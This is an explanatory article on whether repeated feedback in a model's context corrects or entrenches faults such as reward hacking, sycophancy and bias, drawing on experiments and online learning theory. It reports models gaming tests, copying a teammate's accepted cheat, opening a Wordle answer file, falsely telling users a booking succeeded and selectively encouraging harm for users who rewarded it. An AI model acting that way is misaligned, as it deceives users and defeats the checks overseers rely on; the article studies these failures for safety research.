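# Whether repeated feedback corrects or entrenches a deployed model's misbehaviour

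## What does it mean for feedback to correct or entrench a fault?

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its context, all the text it reads before it answers. Developers usually keep the weights fixed between releases, but the context changes all the time. A chat assistant rereads the conversation before each reply. A coding agent, a model that can edit files and run programs, rereads its earlier attempts and their test results. Some agents also have persistent memory, which keeps notes, rules or past cases from one session for use in later ones. A deployed model can therefore behave differently from one attempt to the next with the same weights, and the record of how earlier attempts went may make a fault rarer or more common.

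### The loop

An episode, or round, is one attempt at a task followed by feedback. The model reads the task and whatever record exists of earlier rounds, then produces an attempt, which may be an answer, a program or a move in a game. Feedback arrives as text: a score, an outcome such as "three of five tests passed", or a user's remark that the answer looks wrong. The software around the model adds the attempt and the feedback to the record, and the next round begins. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, write that last step as

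Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ ⊕ (τₜ, rₜ)

Here τₜ is the attempt in round t, rₜ is its reward, ⊕ means adding one text to the end of another, and the starting record C₀ is empty. A model with weights θ draws each attempt at random from π_θ(τ | q, Cₜ₋₁), the probabilities it gives to possible attempts, given the task q and the record so far, Cₜ₋₁. The weights don't change between rounds, so anything the model gains or loses from one round to the next must come through C.

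In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), Song, Moeini and colleagues ran this loop on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach 24. Before each new try, the prompt contained the model's earlier solutions, with the word "Reward" and a number after each step. Researchers call this kind of improvement in-context reinforcement learning. Studies differ in which past attempts they include in the prompt. Song and colleagues kept as many as would fit, while Kwon and colleagues showed at most ten, picked at random. One variant in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) leaves out failed attempts, meaning every episode that earned no reward.

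Retraining on user ratings changes θ instead. The developer collects ratings from many conversations, adjusts the weights to make well-rated replies more likely, and releases the new version to everyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) gives an early demonstration of how this can go wrong, using a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, retrained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to say that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed out of the user's sight. In a therapy-like setting where only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to pick out those users and behaved properly with the rest, and its scores on standard sycophancy tests hardly changed. The method has since reached products. *Improving Composer through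 real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model on live users' reactions and ships a new version as often as every five hours. A fault that retraining puts into the weights reaches every user and survives a blank context, whereas one that comes from the record ends when someone clears the record, unless persistent memory preserves it.

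### Three faults

Bias here means a steady lean toward some answers for reasons unrelated to the task. For example, a hiring assistant is biased if it tends to prefer whichever of two equally good candidates is listed first. The layout of the record can produce such a lean by itself. When Kwon and colleagues moved a model's best past program to the end of the record without changing its text or score, the share of new attempts that reproduced it rose from 3.0% to 13.2%.

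Reward hacking means raising a score in a way that does not serve the intended task. For example, a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a failing test pass, and the assistant writes a line that returns the number the test expects. The test result is a proxy score because it only partly measures what the programmer wants. *COBALT* (2026), a study of code generation over several turns, covers a less blatant case. The model cannot edit the tests, some of which are wrong, and it changes a correct program to pass the incorrect ones.

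Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a user shares a business plan and says they are proud of it, and the assistant praises the plan without mentioning that the profit figures don't add up. Agreement alone isn't evidence of sycophancy, because the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a grader that judges the user's claim before the reply, and it counts only agreement with claims that called for correction. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) defines the fault as support for a factual claim that follows the user's apparent stance beyond what any new evidence from the user warrants. The condition about evidence matters in a feedback loop because a user's objection may contain a good argument, and a model should change its answer in response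 to one.

### Correction, persistence and entrenchment

Let mₜ be the share of runs that misbehave in round t, and let kₜ be the share in comparison runs with no feedback or scrambled feedback. Every run starts from an empty record, so m₁ and k₁ differ only by chance. The effect of the feedback by round t is therefore mₜ − kₜ.

Correction means that feedback causes misbehaviour to fall over successive episodes, so mₜ has to drop below kₜ as well as below m₁. If cheating falls from 30% to 20% with both true and random scores, the scores corrected nothing. Persistence means that misbehaviour stays at its starting rate regardless of the feedback. Entrenchment means that the accumulated record increases misbehaviour or makes it more resistant to contrary evidence. The record includes past attempts as well as feedback, and those attempts may do harm even if nobody scored them, so a test for entrenchment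 also needs runs with no record. Resistance can grow while the rate stays flat. To detect this, an experimenter can give the same contrary evidence to a model with an empty record and to one with ten rounds behind it, then compare how often each changes its behaviour.

Telling whether feedback corrects or entrenches a fault requires a measure of behaviour that is separate from the feedback. If an assistant's thumbs-up rate climbs over ten rounds, its answers may have become better or merely more flattering, and the ratings look the same either way. Song and colleagues write r for the reward that the model receives and r* for the true measure. In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 both wrote the solutions and supplied r by rating each step from 0 to 3. An algebra program supplied r* by checking whether the expression came to 24. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, r and r*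 were the same number, so a model that gamed the score would have looked successful.

A company can make the same mistake at scale by relying on users' approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that users in a small trial liked an update to GPT-4o, and that no pre-release test tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. The update had retrained the model's weights, but approval is just as poor a measure when a model receives it in its context.

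Botas and colleagues offer a measure of sycophancy that involves nobody's approval. For each claim they fit

logit(c) = α + β · logit(v)

where v is the probability that the user's message seems to give the claim, c is the probability that the reply seems to give it, and logit(p) is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The score is 100β, averaged over claims. At 20, the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about zero when users discussed a claim and 19 when they set a task that took the claim for granted. A study whose later rounds contained more tasks and less discussion would therefore find sycophancy rising in a model that had learned nothing, which is one more reason to give the comparison runs the same prompts.

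Kwon and colleagues' design is a good model for the comparison runs. In different runs, the record of past attempts had true rewards, flipped rewards (the best attempts got the worst scores), random rewards, or no rewards. In a final group, the model had no record and tried again each time. If random rewards produce the same curve as true ones, the content of the feedback cannot explain the curve. But changing a reward in round one alters the attempt in round two, so by round ten the records differ in their attempts as well as their scores. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which they drew five attempts in advance, kept them fixed, and changed only the rewards. As another control, Song and colleagues set every reward to zero. This control is not fully neutral, because a column of zeros implies that every attempt failed.

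The mere presence of extra text can also change behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. Conversation from a different persona also raised it, while long analytical text with nothing personal in it lowered it slightly. These two comparisons let them separate the effect of the user's identity from the effects of social talk and length, which they could not have done by comparing the profile only with an empty context.

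### Two traps in reading the results

Many studies report the share of runs in which the model has misbehaved at least once by round t, which cannot fall as t increases. If a model has a constant 10% chance of misbehaving in each round, independent of earlier rounds, it will have misbehaved in 41% of runs by round five and 65% by round ten. The share also rises when correction is working, only more slowly. The same is true of the share of conversations in which a model has given in to a persistent user at least once.

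Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had three models play runs of ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, with the answer in a file that the model could find and open. They plotted the share of runs in which the model had hacked at least once by each game, and concluded that hacking emerges with experience. But that curve would also climb if the model were equally likely to hack in every game. Only a curve that grew steeper would point to a growing tendency, and the curves are rough because each is based on 20 runs.

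Success rates can be inflated in the same way. Song and colleagues report that their method solved 90% of the Game of 24 puzzles at least once within 50 tries. A single attempt solved 6%, but keeping the best of many attempts with no memory between them solved 49%, so much of the improvement requires no learning. The evidence that the feedback loop helps is the gap between 49% and 90%. Song and colleagues also plot the success rate for each round separately, over all runs, which avoids the problem.

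The other trap is to read repeated misbehaviour as entrenchment when some runs are simply more prone to misbehave than others. If an agent cheats 90% of the time in half of its runs and 10% of the time in the other half, with every round in a run independent, the overall rate is 50%. Nine in ten first-round cheats come from the high-cheating runs, so the cheating rate in the round after a first-round cheat is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. After two cheats in a row it is 89%. This rise looks like entrenchment, even though no cheat affects later rounds. Among runs that begin honestly, the cheating rate is 18% after one honest round and 11% after two, which looks like correction.

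Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive" because a model that had hacked once in a run almost always did so again. They may be right, since a model that has found the answer file can go straight to it next time. But their comparison does not show whether the first hack caused the later ones or the run was prone to hacking from the start. Runs of a single model share the same weights but can differ in the difficulty of their puzzles, and Roth and colleagues found more hacking on harder puzzles. Runs can also differ in a plan that the model happened to write down early on.

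Economists face the same problem. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) examines why people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. Unemployment may itself have raised their risk, which Heckman calls true state dependence, or their risk may have been higher all along, in which case the dependence is spurious. To distinguish the two, he follows each person over time and allows for individual base rates. In his data on married women's employment, methods that handled differences in base rates badly greatly overstated the effect of past work, although a real effect remained for women past their childbearing years.

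An experimenter can choose what history a model sees by writing it into the model's context. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass, and controlled what the record of earlier submissions contained. Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 44% cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 96% cheated when it contained one. For the older gpt-4.1, the figures were 9% and 86%. Because the experimenter decided which agents read about a cheat, the gap cannot be explained by some runs already being more prone to cheating. Most of these records presented the cheat as a teammate's work. When the record presented the identical code as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still copied it, which makes the "addictive" reading of the Wordle runs more plausible.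 The effect is far from universal, though. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

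## Under what conditions does learning theory promise correction?

Online learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies repeated choice, in which a learner acts, receives a reward, and uses the growing record of actions and rewards to choose again. Its theorems give conditions under which any learner must arrive at the best available action. The learner has to keep trying alternatives, the rewards have to rank good behaviour above bad, and the learner's starting tendency has to be weak enough for evidence to shift it.

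### Regret and the Hedge rule

Suppose a learner has K possible actions, and action a would earn a reward rₜ(a), between 0 and 1, in round t. If the learner picks aₜ each time, its regret after T rounds is

Regret(T) = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ)

A learner's regret after T rounds, Regret(T), is what the best single action would have earned over those rounds minus what the learner earned. If the best action would have earned 70 points over 100 rounds and the learner earned 62, its regret is 8. Theorists call a learner "no-regret" if Regret(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows.

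Hedge is a simple no-regret learner. It belongs to a family of rules that, as Arora, Hazan and Kale explain in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (2012), researchers use in many different fields. Hedge keeps a weight for each action, starting at 1, and picks actions with probability in proportion to their weights. After each round it updates every weight:

wₜ₊₁(a) = wₜ(a) · exp(η rₜ(a))

η is the learning rate. With η = 0.5 and two actions that earn 1 and 0 in the first round, the better action's weight grows from 1 to 1.65 and its probability from 50% to 62%. Hedge also needs the rewards of the actions it didn't pick, a setting theorists call full feedback.

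A short argument bounds Hedge's regret. Let G be the total reward Hedge expects to earn and G* the best single action's total. In a round where Hedge expects to earn gₜ, the sum of the weights grows by a factor of at most exp(ηgₜ + η²/8), a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1. After T rounds the sum is therefore at most K · exp(ηG + η²T/8). It is also at least exp(ηG*), the weight of the best action alone. Taking logarithms gives

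G* − G ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8

The best choice of η makes the right-hand side √(T ln K / 2). This matches the order √(T log K) that *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives for full feedback.

If one of the actions is a fault, the regret bound limits how often Hedge commits it. This guarantees correction in the long run but almost nothing in a short conversation. Suppose there are two actions and the faulty one earns 0.2 less in every round, so each faulty round adds 0.2 to the regret. Over 10,000 rounds the bound is 59, so Hedge commits the fault in at most about 294 rounds on average, or 3%. Over ten rounds the bound is 1.9, which would allow nine faulty rounds.

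Hedge's bound holds however the rewards are generated, even if an opponent who knows the rule sets them. But regret compares the learner only with the best single action, so a learner with only bad actions can have zero regret and still behave badly. Regret also takes the sequence of rewards as given, ignoring how the learner's earlier actions affected it. If flattery on Monday leads a user to expect flattery on Tuesday, a consistently honest assistant would have received different ratings. Finally, the formula uses only r, the reward the learner receives, and not r*, the true measure.

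### Trying the alternatives

A chat assistant sees how the user reacts to its reply but never learns how the user would have reacted to a different one. Theorists call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, and call the possible actions arms. According to Slivkins, the best rate for full feedback worsens to order √(KT log K) when the learner sees only the chosen arm's reward, and reaching even that rate requires exploration, which means sometimes trying an arm that currently looks worse.

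A learner that never explores can settle permanently on the worse option. For example, a learner might choose between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5, and otherwise give 0. Under the greedy algorithm, it tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the higher average reward. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the good arm gives 0 on its first try and the bad arm gives 1. The bad arm's average then drifts down toward 0.5 but can never reach 0, because it includes that first success. The good arm's average stays at 0 because the learner never tries it again. In these runs the learner loses an average of 0.1 per round, so expected regret over all runs is at least 0.02 × T after T rounds.

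With probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 the opposite happens, and the learner never leaves the good arm. If it splits ties evenly, it picks the good arm at its first free choice in 55% of runs, compared with 50% by chance. An experimenter who averaged over runs would see a small correction and miss that one run in five had locked onto the worse arm.

More trials at the start reduce the greedy algorithm's risk of failure, but the risk can fall slowly. If the learner tries each arm ten times, the chance that the good arm gives no reward falls to about one in 10,000, but *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that the algorithm has many other ways to fail. With N starting trials per arm, the failure probability falls only in proportion to 1/√N for as long as the gap between the arms is small compared with 1/√N, so quadrupling the trials halves the risk. For a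 gap of 0.1, the risk starts to fall quickly only once N reaches about 100, give or take a constant factor.

Banihashem and colleagues also show that a learner can fail without being strictly greedy. A learner that may judge each arm anywhere within a confidence interval around the arm's average still locks onto the bad arm with a probability that does not vanish as the rounds go by. Pessimism about rarely tried arms gives no protection, but strong optimism does. The standard algorithm UCB1 adds a bonus to each arm's average that is larger the less often the arm has been tried and grows slowly with the number of rounds, T, so it eventually retries every neglected arm. For a fixed gap between the arms' average rewards, its regret grows only with log T. When many people share one record, as buyers share product reviews, a small fraction of moderate optimists is enough to remove most of the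 loss. By analogy, if many sessions of an agent share one memory, a few sessions that try the neglected behaviour could help all the rest.

Greedy learners succeed when what they learn about one arm tells them enough about another. If a learner knows in advance that the two arms' average rewards add up to 1.1, playing the worse arm long enough shows that its average is 0.5, so the other's must be 0.6. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact test for whether greedy learning succeeds in problems with finitely many possible reward patterns. The test looks for a "decoy", a possible pattern in which some inferior arm keeps its true average reward but is the best arm. If no decoy exists, greedy regret grows only logarithmically. If one exists and the learner starts with one trial per arm, it has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of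 playing the decoy arm forever. Slivkins and colleagues find that decoys exist in almost every instance of several standard problems, and *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a positive chance of failure as typical when there are finitely many arms.

Greedy learning can still work well when the situation varies enough from round to round and rewards follow a simple pattern, because different situations force the learner to try different actions. This matters for language models because a deployed model meets varied users and starts with a great deal of knowledge about how actions relate. Feedback in words can also provide information about an action the model didn't take. For example, "I'd rather you had told me the figures were wrong" shows that the user would have preferred a warning about the figures, which a score of 2 out of 5 does not.

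### When the ratings favour the fault

Exploration helps only if the rewards point the right way. Suppose users rate honest answers 0.6 and flattering answers 0.8 in every round, and that Hedge sees both ratings. It starts with equal weights and has a learning rate of 0.5. After t rounds, the odds of flattery are

exp(0.5 × 0.8 × t) / exp(0.5 × 0.6 × t) = exp(0.1 × t)

After 20 rounds the odds of a flattering answer are e² to 1, or 7.4 to 1, so the probability of flattery is 0.88. Hedge has given about 14 flattering answers in those 20 rounds. Its regret on the ratings is 1.2, well within the bound. If an honest answer is worth 1 to the user and a flattering one is worth nothing, its regret on the true measure is 14. The algorithm has worked as designed, and any other no-regret learner would also end up flattering, though the speed would vary.

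Exploration makes correction more likely when feedback is accurate, but it makes a fault more likely when feedback favours that fault. In the second case, a lack of exploration can protect the user. Suppose the ratings are thumbs-up or thumbs-down with the same averages, and a greedy learner tries each kind of answer once. With probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, the honest answer earns approval and the flattering one does not, and the learner stays honest permanently. With better exploration, it would have gone on to learn flattery. A lack of exploration can also protect the user of a coding agent that has not yet noticed that it can edit the tests.

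In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study whether a cleverer learner could notice that the ratings are wrong. Their agent moves between states and observes a reward in each, which may differ from the true reward. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. They prove that if any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent can guarantee a worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible agent.

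The proof pairs each world with another in which a true reward of r* becomes 1 − r*. The corruption also differs, so that the observed rewards are identical in both worlds. The agent therefore behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per round, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. In the rating example, flattery may serve these users better, or the ratings may overstate its value. The ratings fit both possibilities equally well, whether there are twenty rounds of them or twenty thousand.

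Assumptions that make the problem easier do not guarantee correction. Everitt and colleagues limit the number of corrupt states, let the agent move freely between states, and require most states to give high rewards. In cases they construct with n risky states, average regret per round still approaches 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 for ten states. This happens even to a Bayesian agent that tries to infer and maximise the true reward. The agent settles on the state that seems best given the observed rewards and has no way to discover that this state is the corrupt one.

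The agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts an inflated reward. Likewise, the only person who rates a flattering answer is the user it flatters. With what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, the agent can learn a state's reward from other states. They prove that it can then learn the true rewards in finite time if each state's reward is observable either from at least one state known to be uncorrupted, or from more than 2q states of which at most q are corrupt, so that a majority vote gives the right answer. For example, three reviewers of an assistant's conversations are enough if at most one is unreliable, but a majority vote doesn't help if all three like flattery.

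Another approach is to weaken the optimisation through quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among all the states that score above some threshold. If 50 states pass the threshold and two are corrupt, the agent lands in a corrupt one 4% of the time, whereas an agent that always takes the top score may do so every time. The drawback is that the quantilising agent will usually miss the best uncorrupted state.

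Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, find a similar limit for models that train against automatic checks, such as unit tests. They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and h the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so the share of correct answers is p(1 − h). If p rises but h rises enough to lower p(1 − h), the model earns more reward while giving a smaller share of correct answers. For example, if p rises from 50% to 60% while h rises from 10% to 30%, correct answers fall from 45% to 42% of all answers, and accepted wrong answers rise from 5% to 18%.

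Moya and colleagues then ask what a monitor could learn from the complete training record. A world with no accepted errors and a world with many produce the same record, because the checker's verdicts are the same in both. So no monitor can tell the two worlds apart using only that record, and no controller that relies on it can guarantee fewer errors without giving up correct answers. The paper deals with retraining, but this part of the argument depends only on the records being identical, so it also applies to a model that reads its scores as text. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers for correctness. In their experiments, including one that trained a language model, corrections from partial audits reduced accepted errors and raised correctness.

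These results apply to a learner with no other information about which rewards to distrust. A language model has such information. Its training data describes test-tampering and flattery, and its developers have trained it to treat both as wrong. The record in Vaid's experiments could not have taught Claude Opus 5.5 to report the faulty test, so the model must have learned this from its training or its instructions. Such prior knowledge can also hinder correction, because a model may have learned that people tend to reward flattery.

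### How far true quality follows the score

A flawed score may do no harm at first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways to raise a score: retraining the weights, selecting among several outputs, and revising a persistent prompt or memory. The proxy gap is the average score minus the average true reward, both on the same scale. If the scorer's error always lies within a range of width M, the gap can change by at most M√(d/2), where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved from its starting point.

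This limits the damage that a small change in behaviour can do, but a small edit to a prompt can cause a large change in behaviour. A larger change also doesn't always bring a larger gap. Wahi gives an example with three outputs in which one set of policies reaches a distance of 0.28 from the start and has a gap of 0.33, while another reaches only 0.013 but has a gap of 0.40 because it moves toward the output that the scorer overrates. In practice, changing text alone can be enough to cause this. Wahi describes a production system in which a change to a prompt raised one pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the automated judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

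A numerical example from Wahi shows how the position of a scoring error matters. A model has five possible outputs, and two different scorers rate them:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

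One of the optimisers in the example multiplies each starting probability by exp(λ × score) and rescales. Hedge does the same when the scores stay constant, with λ equal to the learning rate times the number of rounds. At a learning rate of 0.5 under scorer A, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 after 12 rounds, as probability moves from the useless output a to the good output c. It then falls to 0.40 by round 40, as probability moves to the overrated outputs d and e. The average score rises throughout, from 0.30 to 0.79 at round 12 and 0.92 at round 40. Scorer B overrates an output that is already common, so the average true reward falls from the first round, to 0.09 by round 40.

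In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) try to give a general way to predict how selecting answers by score affects their true quality. Their main case is best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They rank answers by score and ask whether true quality rises or falls with score at each end of the ranking. If it rises at both ends, the quality of the selected answer keeps improving as n grows. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, quality first improves and then declines. If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, quality first declines and then improves. If it falls at both ends, quality declines from the start.

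This scheme needs two qualifications. First, where the model starts matters as much as the shape of the scoring error. Under scorer B, true quality rises with score from e to c and collapses only at a, so the scheme predicts a rise and then a fall. But half of the model's probability already sits on a, beyond the peak, so selection only does harm. Second, Khalaf and colleagues go too far in stating that, for any bounded measure of quality, true quality can change direction at most once as n grows. Suppose that the lower half of the ranking contains good answers, the next 40% bad ones, the next 9.9% good ones and the top 0.1% bad ones. The chance of selecting a good answer is then 0.5ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ, which falls from 60% at n = 1 to 39% at n = 3, rises to 95% at n = 50, and falls to 37% at n = 1,000. The claim holds if quality changes direction no more than once along the ranking.

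In the familiar case where true quality rises and then falls, the remedy is to stop near the peak. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for finding the peak, but it needs a sample of answers whose true quality is known, because the score keeps rising both before and after the peak. For the same reason, an early improvement in a feedback loop is no evidence that later rounds will help.

### A starting tendency that evidence can move

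Even exact feedback has to overcome the model's prior tendencies. Under Bayes' rule, the odds on a hypothesis after some evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of each independent observation, which is how much more probable that observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a model's behaviour reflects odds of 99 to 1 that users want agreement rather than correction, and each objection is 1.5 times as probable if they want correction. After 11 objections the combined factor is 1.5¹¹ ≈ 86, which is too small to outweigh the prior odds. After 12 it is about 130, and the odds favour correction. If each objection is only 1.1 times as probable, this takes 49 objections. Hedge is also slow to overcome a strong starting preference. At a learning rate of 0.5, a habit that starts with 99 times the weight of an alternative whose reward is 0.2 higher per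 round keeps the larger weight for 46 rounds.

For feedback to correct a learner, the observations have to be independent. If one user makes the same complaint twelve times, a sound learner should count it as little more than one complaint. No amount of evidence helps if the learner starts by giving the alternative hypothesis a probability of exactly zero.

Whether this arithmetic describes a language model is a separate matter. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, sets out the case that it does, at least approximately. In training, a model meets many documents that each follow some hidden pattern, and the best way to predict the next word is to weigh the possible patterns by how well they fit the text so far. For a pattern f and examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) in the context,

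P(f | examples) ∝ P(f) · Πᵢ f(yᵢ | xᵢ)

P(f) is the prior, the weight that training gave the pattern before the model saw the examples. The derivation assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, and that the model is flexible enough to approximate the ideal calculation. Fan notes that real models can depart from the ideal because they are sensitive to order, as Kwon and colleagues' model was.

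The formula also suggests how a record could entrench a fault when the yᵢ are the model's own earlier answers. An ideal learner would identify these answers as its own and not treat them as evidence about what the task requires. A model that treats them as examples to continue would count each past fault as evidence for the faulty habit. If the odds in favour of the habit again start at 99 to 1, and each faulty answer is twice as probable under the habit as under the alternative, then each round multiplies the odds by 2 for the answer and divides them by 1.5 for the objection. After 12 rounds the odds have grown to about 3,100 to 1, although every objection was correct.

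### Learning from failed attempts

A model given only a score for a failed attempt has to work out why it failed. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, analyse what happens when a model also reflects on its failures. They treat an attempt as a sequence of steps, each with a limited number of options. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.5, a fresh 20-step attempt succeeds about once in a million tries. In their theory, the model names a step as wrong after each failure, which lowers the odds of it taking that step in later attempts by a fixed factor.

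The result depends on which step the model identifies as the mistake. If it can find the earliest mistake with reasonable probability, at least after meeting the same mistake several times, the number of attempts it needs grows roughly in proportion to n × W, because ruling out an early wrong step also rules out everything that could follow from it. If it finds only mistakes in the second half of the attempt, then under the theory's assumptions its chance of getting the first step right doesn't improve until it has failed 2^(n/2) times, which is 1,024 times for a 20-step problem. Fresh attempts with no memory would do as well. For example, if a coding agent decides at step two to make the tests pass by any means, feedback on the final program may remove one trick after another without changing that decision.

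Wolf and colleagues also prove that praising a wrong step lowers the chance of success, because it draws later attempts toward that step. They conclude that using feedback to rule out errors is safer than using it to reinforce what seems right. Accepting a model's cheat is one way of praising a wrong step.

Experiments by Wolf and colleagues partly support the theory. A small model, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, often found the first error they had planted in arithmetic and algebra, with some late misses. In competition mathematics, some of a model's self-corrections lowered its chance of success, while a few raised it a great deal. Models also returned to lines of reasoning they had already rejected. The theory assumes such loops don't occur, but Wolf and colleagues attribute many of the failures they observed to them. The models in these tests were small, and the strongest current ones may loop less.

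### Assumptions a language model may not meet

The Hedge algorithm's update rule raises the odds of choosing actions that earned high rewards. A language model has no such built-in rule. Its response to the word "Reward" and a number depends on what it learned in training, and its effective learning rate may be high, zero or even negative.

The record may also be incomplete. The theorems above assume the learner can use every past reward, but a prompt holds a limited number of attempts. One of the designs in the previous section also leaves out attempts that earned nothing. In theory, this omission prevents the learner from comparing success rates. Suppose an agent has tried a bad method ten times with five successes and a good method once with one success. A record of successes alone shows five examples of the bad method and one of the good.

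The number of rounds needed also depends on the number of possible actions. For two actions, Hedge's bound guarantees an average regret below 0.1 after 35 rounds. If the actions are the 10¹⁰⁰ possible replies of some length, the same guarantee takes about 11,500 rounds, even if the learner sees the reward of every possible reply in every round. With bandit feedback, it would take too many rounds to reach in practice. A model can improve within ten rounds only by generalising from one reply to many similar ones, and that depends on its prior knowledge, which these bounds leave out.

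Language models explore a little by accident, because they usually draw their replies at random. But a model that behaves the same way 99% of the time tries the alternative only once in a hundred rounds on average, so the chance that it tries it at all in ten rounds is a little under 10%.

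## Do models follow the reward or copy the examples in front of them?

When a model's attempts improve as it sees more of its past attempts and their scores, it may be learning from the scores or imitating the attempts. If those past attempts include five programs that cheated on a test, each marked as a failure, a model that learns from the scores should cheat less often, while one that imitates the attempts may cheat more.

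### Gains from scored attempts

Song and colleagues make the strongest case that models follow the scores. Their prompts contained the task, the scored attempts and a short instruction. In one version, the instruction alternated between asking for a response unlike all the earlier ones and asking for the best response the model could build from the highest-scoring ones. They compared their method with best-of-n and with two methods that use written criticism. In Self-Refine, a model criticises its own answer and revises it. In Reflexion, it writes a note after each attempt about what went wrong and reads its notes before trying again. On the Game of 24, Self-Refine solved 47% of the puzzles and Reflexion 44%. Neither solved more than best-of-n, and each solved about half as many as Song and colleagues' method.

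In a creative writing task, GPT-4.1 had to write four paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence, and rated its own drafts for coherence. An automated judge chose the texts written with the scored record over Reflexion's in 59% of comparisons, over Self-Refine's in 86% and over best-of-n's in 94%. In ScienceWorld, GPT-4.1 mini did about 20% better with the scored record than with the other methods. The advantage was less consistent in open models. For example, on AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode solved 83% of the problems with Self-Refine and 80% with the scored record.

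Outperforming Reflexion doesn't prove that the model used the scores, so Song and colleagues also ran one version with every score set to zero and another with no scores. Performance fell, but the all-zero scores were not a neutral control, and the version with no scores also had a different instruction, which always asked for a new kind of response. In a more convincing test, the model had to write the abstracts of scientific papers published after its training data ended. The score measured overlap with the real abstract, which the model could not have memorised. Overlap kept rising over 200 rounds, while best-of-n and Reflexion soon levelled off.

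An older study, *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* by Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, found that a plain scored record was not enough. Their models sorted short texts into categories, for example assigning bank customers' questions to one of 77 topics. After each guess the record stated whether it was right, but never gave the correct topic. The study compared three algorithms:

- Naive puts every past guess and its verdict into the prompt.
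- Naive+ discards the wrong guesses and raises the randomness of the model's answers.
- Stochastic also discards the wrong guesses, and includes each right one in a given prompt with a probability of only 10%, so that changing prompts lead the model to try different answers.

The Naive method produced little learning, while the other two worked well. The Stochastic method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the bank questions from 6.2% to 72.2%. When Monea and colleagues removed the verdicts or inverted them, almost all of the gain disappeared.

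### Changing the scores and keeping the attempts

Kwon and colleagues reproduced the basic improvement and found that most of it remained without correct scores. They tested Qwen-3.5-9B on ScienceWorld and two sets of programming exercises, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, in which a program's score is the share of tests it passes. The model did better with a record than without one on all three, whether the scores in the record were true, flipped, random or missing. On the programming tasks, it did slightly worse with flipped scores than with true ones. The difference in performance between true and random scores was −0.8 points in ScienceWorld, where results spanned about 80 points, and at most 0.03 on the programming tasks, where scores run from 0 to 1.

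None of these differences was statistically significant, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect. On MBPP+, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of true over random scores was −0.04 to 0.10.

In the version with a fixed record of five attempts, Kwon and colleagues tested six models on 60 programming problems each, for 360 model-problem pairs. In 213 pairs, a record with true scores did no better than no record. In 133, the record helped, but random or flipped scores did at least as well as true ones. The record helped and true scores beat both random and flipped ones in only 14 pairs (3.9%).

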